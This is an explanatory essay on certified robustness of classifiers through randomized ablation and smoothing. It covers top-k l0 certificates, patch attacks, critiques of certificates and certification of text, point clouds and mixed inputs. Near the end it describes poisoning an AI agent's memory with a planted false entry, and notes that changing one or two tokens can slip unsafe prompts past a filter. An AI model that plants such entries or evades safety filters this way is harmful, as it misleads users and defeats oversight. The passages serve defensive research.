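For this patch, which influences 25% of the votes, the shared budget raises certified top-3 accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and certified top-5 accuracy by 16.8. When the patch is only 23 pixels wide and influences 18% of the votes, the top-3 gain falls to 7.2 points. The gain may also be smaller for ablation on ImageNet, because five changed pixels influence only 9.6% of the votes.

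PatchGuard is better for a single label because it leaves out a run of neighbouring copies when it counts each label's votes, which limits what a patch can contribute. This also discards genuine votes. Without an attack, the true label is among PatchGuard's top three for 81.3% of the images, compared with 84.2% for the other two methods. For two or more labels, CostCert does at least as well at every patch size in the main ImageNet comparison, and its lead grows as the list gets longer.

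Ablation can defend lists of three on ImageNet against changes to at most 68 pixels. Zhou and colleagues put its limit at five, which was part of their reason for leaving it out of their experiments. Ablation still could not have competed, because even the 23-by-23 patch contains 529 pixels. To certify that many for a list of three, it could keep no more than 130 of the 50,176 pixels in each copy.

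CostCert's advantage is clearest for very large patches. A square 96 pixels wide covers 18% of the picture and touches 114 of the 224 stripes. If all stripes vote for the right label, it keeps at least 110 votes whatever the attacker does. The attacker can use the other 114 to raise one rival to 110 votes, but raising two would take 220. For the 2,365 ImageNet pictures with unanimous votes, CostCert therefore guarantees a place in the top two. The older certificates compare the right label with each rival separately, as if each of the 999 rivals could receive all 114 votes, so they guarantee only a place among all 1,000 labels. With lists of five or ten labels, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of the images at this patch size, depending on the dataset and the length of the list, and PatchGuard certified none.

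## What the guarantee means for a deployed classifier

A certificate from the theorem of Jia and colleagues guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that one label stays in the top k no matter how an attacker changes up to r pixels of the image. It does not guarantee the label's rank or the other k − 1 labels.

### One label or the whole list

Take the dog image once more, with three labels returned, 50 of 1,024 pixels kept and exact vote shares. The theorem certifies "dog" for four changed pixels, which affect 18.2% of the copies. Suppose all the affected copies had voted "cat", and the attacker splits the new votes between "deer" and "frog":

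| Label | Share before the attack | Share after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| cat | 30.0% | 11.8% |
| horse | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| deer | 10.0% | 16.6% |
| frog | 5.0% | 16.6% |

The list changes from "dog, cat, horse" to "dog, deer, frog". The certificate for "dog" still holds, but the attacker has chosen the other two labels. The certificate would not have prevented this even if "frog" were an offensive label.

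To guarantee the whole list, one has to prove that every label on it stays. The easiest change for the attacker is to swap the label in place k with the one in place k + 1, by taking Δ(r) from the former and giving Δ(r) to the latter. The set of labels is therefore safe if

(share of the label in place k) − (share of the label in place k + 1) > 2Δ(r).

For k = 1, this is the gap certificate of Levine and Feizi. The attacker's shared budget no longer helps the defender, because the attacker needs to replace only one label to change the set. On the dog image, "horse" leads "deer" by 5 percentage points, and changing one pixel can close a gap of 9.8 points. So the whole list has a radius of 0, although "dog" has a radius of 4 and "cat" a radius of 2.

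The kth-ranked label can have at most 1/k of the votes, so a guarantee for the whole list requires 2Δ(r) to be below 1/k. For three labels at the default settings, such a guarantee can cover at most 3 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on ImageNet, compared with 27 and 68 for a single member of the list. Even these radii require each of the three labels to have about a third of the votes.

The list of top predictions is least stable for the clearest photographs, because the labels below first place have so few votes. Suppose one label has 98.5% of the votes on an ImageNet photograph, enough to certify that it stays in the top three with a certified radius of at least 66 pixels. The second and third labels then share at most 1.5% of the votes. Changing a single pixel can affect 2.0% of the votes, so in the worst case it replaces both labels.

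Keeping a harmful label off the list also gets harder as the list grows. Such a label is certain to stay out if the label in place k leads it by more than 2Δ(r), but the label in place k has fewer votes as k increases. With k = 1, a certificate for the leading label keeps every other label out. A service that must return several labels could show only those above a minimum vote share. A harmful label with share q cannot reach that minimum if q + Δ(r) is below it.

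### Certifying a label without knowing the true one

The benchmark accuracies count certificates for the true label. A user does not know the true label, so they have to use a pilot sample to choose which label to certify. They can certify it only for the image as received, which an attacker may already have altered.

Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that such a certificate must cover the change from the received image back to the original. The number of changed pixels is the same in both directions, so if an attacker changed five pixels, the original differs from the received image in those five. If a label has a certified radius of at least 5 on the received image, it was therefore also in the top k for the original. The user learns that an attack of this size did not put the label on the list, though the label may still be wrong. The user also knows that no label dropped out only if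 all k labels have a certified radius of at least 5.

Confirming the guarantee from the received image takes more votes than the benchmark requires. For a radius of five pixels and k = 3, the rule that uses only the label's own share requires 47.2% of the votes on the original CIFAR-10 image, or 34.6% on ImageNet. An attack can lower the label's share by up to Δ(5), and the label must still meet the same requirement on the received image. Ignoring sampling error, the original image therefore needs a share of 69.4% on CIFAR-10 or 44.2% on ImageNet. For some of the images counted in the benchmark's 78.0% and 69.2%, the true label would stay in the top three under attack, but the user might be unable to confirm it.

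### Five pixels and 100,000 classifications

Jia and colleagues motivate the l0 limit partly by attacks in the physical world, but five pixels are only 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.01% of an ImageNet image. A sticker that covers 1% of an ImageNet image alters about 500 pixels, and even the 68-pixel limit for three labels is only slightly more than an 8 × 8 square. Certificates for contiguous patches suit stickers better. Someone who uploads an image file can usually change every pixel in it and has no reason to change only five. The guarantee fits an attacker who controls only a few scattered measurements, which is unusual for photographs but common for other data.

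Computing time is a more practical obstacle. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, allow tens of milliseconds for a self-driving car to interpret a camera image, and hundreds for content moderation or a face check at login. They conclude that smoothing is too slow for real-time use even with hundreds or thousands of network runs per image, and Jia and colleagues use 100,000. Cullen and colleagues note that the runs are independent, so a user can spread them over any number of processors, each with only enough memory for the network. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

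Many certificates need far fewer than 100,000 runs. Seven copies that all agree are enough to certify, with 99.9% confidence, that an ImageNet label stays in the top three when an attacker changes up to five pixels. With a fixed sample of 100 copies, a label needs a little over half of the votes. The full 100,000 runs are useful mainly when a label's vote share is close to the required share, or for finding the largest radius that can be certified for a label.

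The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a user must still run the base classifier more than once for each image. A single run on the complete image is faster but provides no guarantee.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. Their main argument is that attacked images can have certificates too, since a wrong prediction can be as stable as a right one. A user therefore cannot tell from the certificate whether someone has altered the image.

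A top-k certificate under the l0 norm applies to the image the classifier receives, which may already have been altered. An attacker who changes 200 pixels might put "wolf" in the top three with enough votes for the user to certify that it would stay there if any five more pixels changed. The certificate would be correct, but the user would learn nothing from it about the original photograph.

If the attacker can change at most r pixels, though, a label with a certified radius of r on the received image was also in the original image's top-k list. Cullen and colleagues accept this when the attacker's limit is known, and add that the prediction may still be wrong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a user can know that limit. A user rarely has a basis for knowing how many pixels an attacker could change in an uploaded file.

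Zhang and colleagues instead guarantee that their detector catches every successful attack within a limited l2 size. The detector measures the margin, which is the difference between the network's highest score and the next one. The margin is zero at the point where the prediction changes, so a limit on how fast the scores can change with the image also limits the margin of any image that an attack of the allowed size has moved past that point. The detector rejects every image with a margin this small, including all successful attacks of that size.

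For ordinary networks, the exact rate at which scores can change cannot be computed in practice, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each image, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected all the attacks tested, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of these. The detectors also reject many unaltered images. At an l2 limit of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of them, and training the network on adversarial examples reduced this to 32.2%.

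Another objection is that attackers need not keep to the certificate's norm. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for converting a guarantee from one norm to another, but it does not apply to the l0 norm. Brightening every pixel by a barely visible amount changes every ablated copy. An l0 certificate therefore guarantees nothing against l2 attacks, however small, although a large enough l2 certificate does cover a few changed pixels.

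They also warn that a published radius helps attackers by showing where no adversarial example can exist, and recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This information seems less useful to attackers when the radius counts pixels. An attacker who knows that changing up to four pixels of a CIFAR-10 image won't work can start with five, but this rules out only about 0.5% of the possible sets of up to five pixels.

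Cullen and colleagues doubt that results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet transfer to the data that users have. This criticism also applies to the top-k image results, which rest on 500 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues also object that an l2 radius of 2 gives a user little idea of the risk. An l0 radius is easier to understand because it is a number of pixels, such as five.

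Cullen and colleagues also call for carefully tested code. This matters for ablation because the certificate assumes that the attacker cannot predict which pixels the copies will keep. Zargarbashi and colleagues state the same assumption for their noise, which they draw afresh for every query. If a service saved computation by reusing the same thousand selections of pixels for every query, an attacker who knew them could target pixels that happen to appear unusually often.

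In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues consider the replies that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, and that these methods are for technical users, who can be expected to understand the limits. They answer that the word "guarantee" encourages people to neglect other protections, and that non-technical decision-makers will eventually rely on it. Their argument is about how people present certificates, not about the mathematics, and they offer no measurements of how users behave. Jia and colleagues state the number of changed pixels next to their headline accuracy. A product description that shortened this to "certified robust" would omit that limit and could mislead readers in the way Cullen and colleagues describe.

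### A cheaper test with an average guarantee

In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed the shorter test described earlier, which they call a proxy certificate. Before deployment, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, add noise to each image once, and record the network's confidence in the predicted label. They set a confidence threshold high enough that images without a certificate rarely pass. After deployment, the test adds noise to each received image once and compares the network's confidence with the threshold.

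On average, the test accepts a changed prediction for at most 5% of images, even if an attacker alters every image within the limit, provided that the original images resemble those used to set the threshold. At an l2 limit of 0.14 on ImageNet, the measured rate was 2.3%. But the share of images that pass falls quickly as the attack gets larger, to 29.0% at a limit of 0.5, compared with 54.7% for ordinary smoothing.

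Because the guarantee is an average, the error rate for a rare class can exceed 5%, as Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that the attacker does not control which images arrive, which someone could violate by repeatedly submitting images from a class with a high error rate. They suggest using the method for auditing large datasets, for monitoring, and for deciding when to run the full certificate. The method answers the objection about computation well, but it makes the concern about users' expectations more pressing, because users can easily mistake an average guarantee for one about each image.

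The method has been tested on l2 changes to images and on words inserted into texts. It should work with ablation in principle, since it needs only a limit on how far a vote share can move, but the default settings leave little room. The way of setting the threshold that takes less computation requires subtracting Δ(r) from the permitted 5%. On CIFAR-10, Δ(r) is 4.9 percentage points for one changed pixel. On ImageNet, it is 3.9 points for two pixels and more than 5 for three.

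A more thorough version uses many noisy copies of each calibration image to estimate how often the image passes, then counts Δ(r) only for images that the full certificate rejects. If the certificate rejected 30.8% of ImageNet images, as in the top-3 benchmark at five pixels, the deduction would be about 2.9 points, which leaves some room for a useful test.

### Points, words and memories

The theorem applies to any input with d separate features, not just pixels, as long as the method keeps e of them at random and the attacker changes at most r.

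Jia and colleagues also tested it on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional objects in 40 classes. Each object is a cloud of points, and one feature is one point with all its coordinates. They kept 16 points per copy, used 10,000 copies and obtained these certified accuracies:

| Changed points | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.9% | 90.1% |
| 20 | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| 30 | 70.0% | 82.9% |
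| 40 | 64.9% | 80.3% |
| 50 | 57.0% | 77.5% |

The advantage of returning three labels grows from 12.2 percentage points at 10 changed points to 20.5 at 50. On images with one to five changed pixels, it stays flat or shrinks. This fits the earlier calculation that longer lists add the most robustness against larger attacks. Fifty points are still a small part of the object, because with 16 points kept, a top-1 certificate at this radius requires a cloud of more than about 1,180 points.

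In a text, each feature is a token (a word or part of a word), and a special mask token can stand for "no information". If the method masks each token independently with probability β, the attacker cannot affect a copy only when all r changed tokens are masked, which happens with probability βʳ. With β = 0.25, changing a single token can affect 75% of the copies. The method cannot mask far more tokens, because a sentence with 95% of its words masked would usually be unreadable.

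Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, found masking too weak against attackers who append tokens to a prompt. So they replace tokens with random ones, although this works worse than masking for images. When the attacker could change any token, the average certified radius for a filter for unsafe prompts was only 1.02 tokens. They explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

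Counting changed positions also works poorly for text of varying length. Changing "the dog barked" to "the old dog barked" moves every word after "old" by one position. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts edits, each of which inserts, deletes or substitutes one token. Its method deletes random tokens without leaving a mask, so texts of different lengths can produce the same shortened copy. Longer texts can lose a larger fraction of their tokens and still be understood, so the deletion rate depends on the length. The paper certifies single labels, but also derives the upper bounds on rivals' vote shares that a top-k certificate would need.

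Delattre and colleagues mainly study mixed inputs. In a table of census data, a feature is a categorical field, such as a person's occupation, and the attacker may also change the numerical fields within an l2 limit. In a prompt with a picture, a feature is a text token, and the l2 limit applies to the picture. The filter in their experiments has to detect combinations of text and picture that are unsafe together, even though each is harmless alone.

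An attack can stay within the radii of separate text and picture certificates and still change the decision, so protecting against combined changes requires a joint certificate. With one appended token, the joint certificate covered an average picture change of l2 size 3.76, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers only the picture. Computing the full range of combinations from 10,000 samples took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU. A faster variant took about 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

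An AI agent's memory may be the closest match to the assumptions behind ablation. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) studies company assistants that store notes from past conversations and retrieve the relevant ones to answer new questions. Here, each stored entry is one feature. An attacker with an ordinary user account can plant a false entry, for example about who must approve an expense, but cannot edit other users' entries.

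The defence retrieves 20 entries and answers the question five times, each time with five entries chosen at random. Another model judges each answer, and the defence takes the majority verdict. If one of the 20 entries is false, it appears in a given run with probability 5/20, which is Δ(1) for d = 20 and e = 5. The attack can succeed only if the false entry appears in at least three of the five runs, which has probability 10.4%. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, while an undefended agent with a smaller memory gave the false answer in 93% to 100% of cases.

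This is a limit on the attack's success rate rather than a certified radius, and it rises to 40.2% for two false entries and 68.4% for three. A rival defence without a proof did somewhat better against one false entry, letting 3.8% of attacks succeed. Sharma's system also signs every entry that arrives through the normal route, which blocks entries written directly into the database. The guarantee still depends on how many entries a legitimate user can get into the retrieved 20. The operator can restrict this number, for instance by rejecting near-duplicates when they are written, but can't restrict how many pixels someone changes in a photograph.
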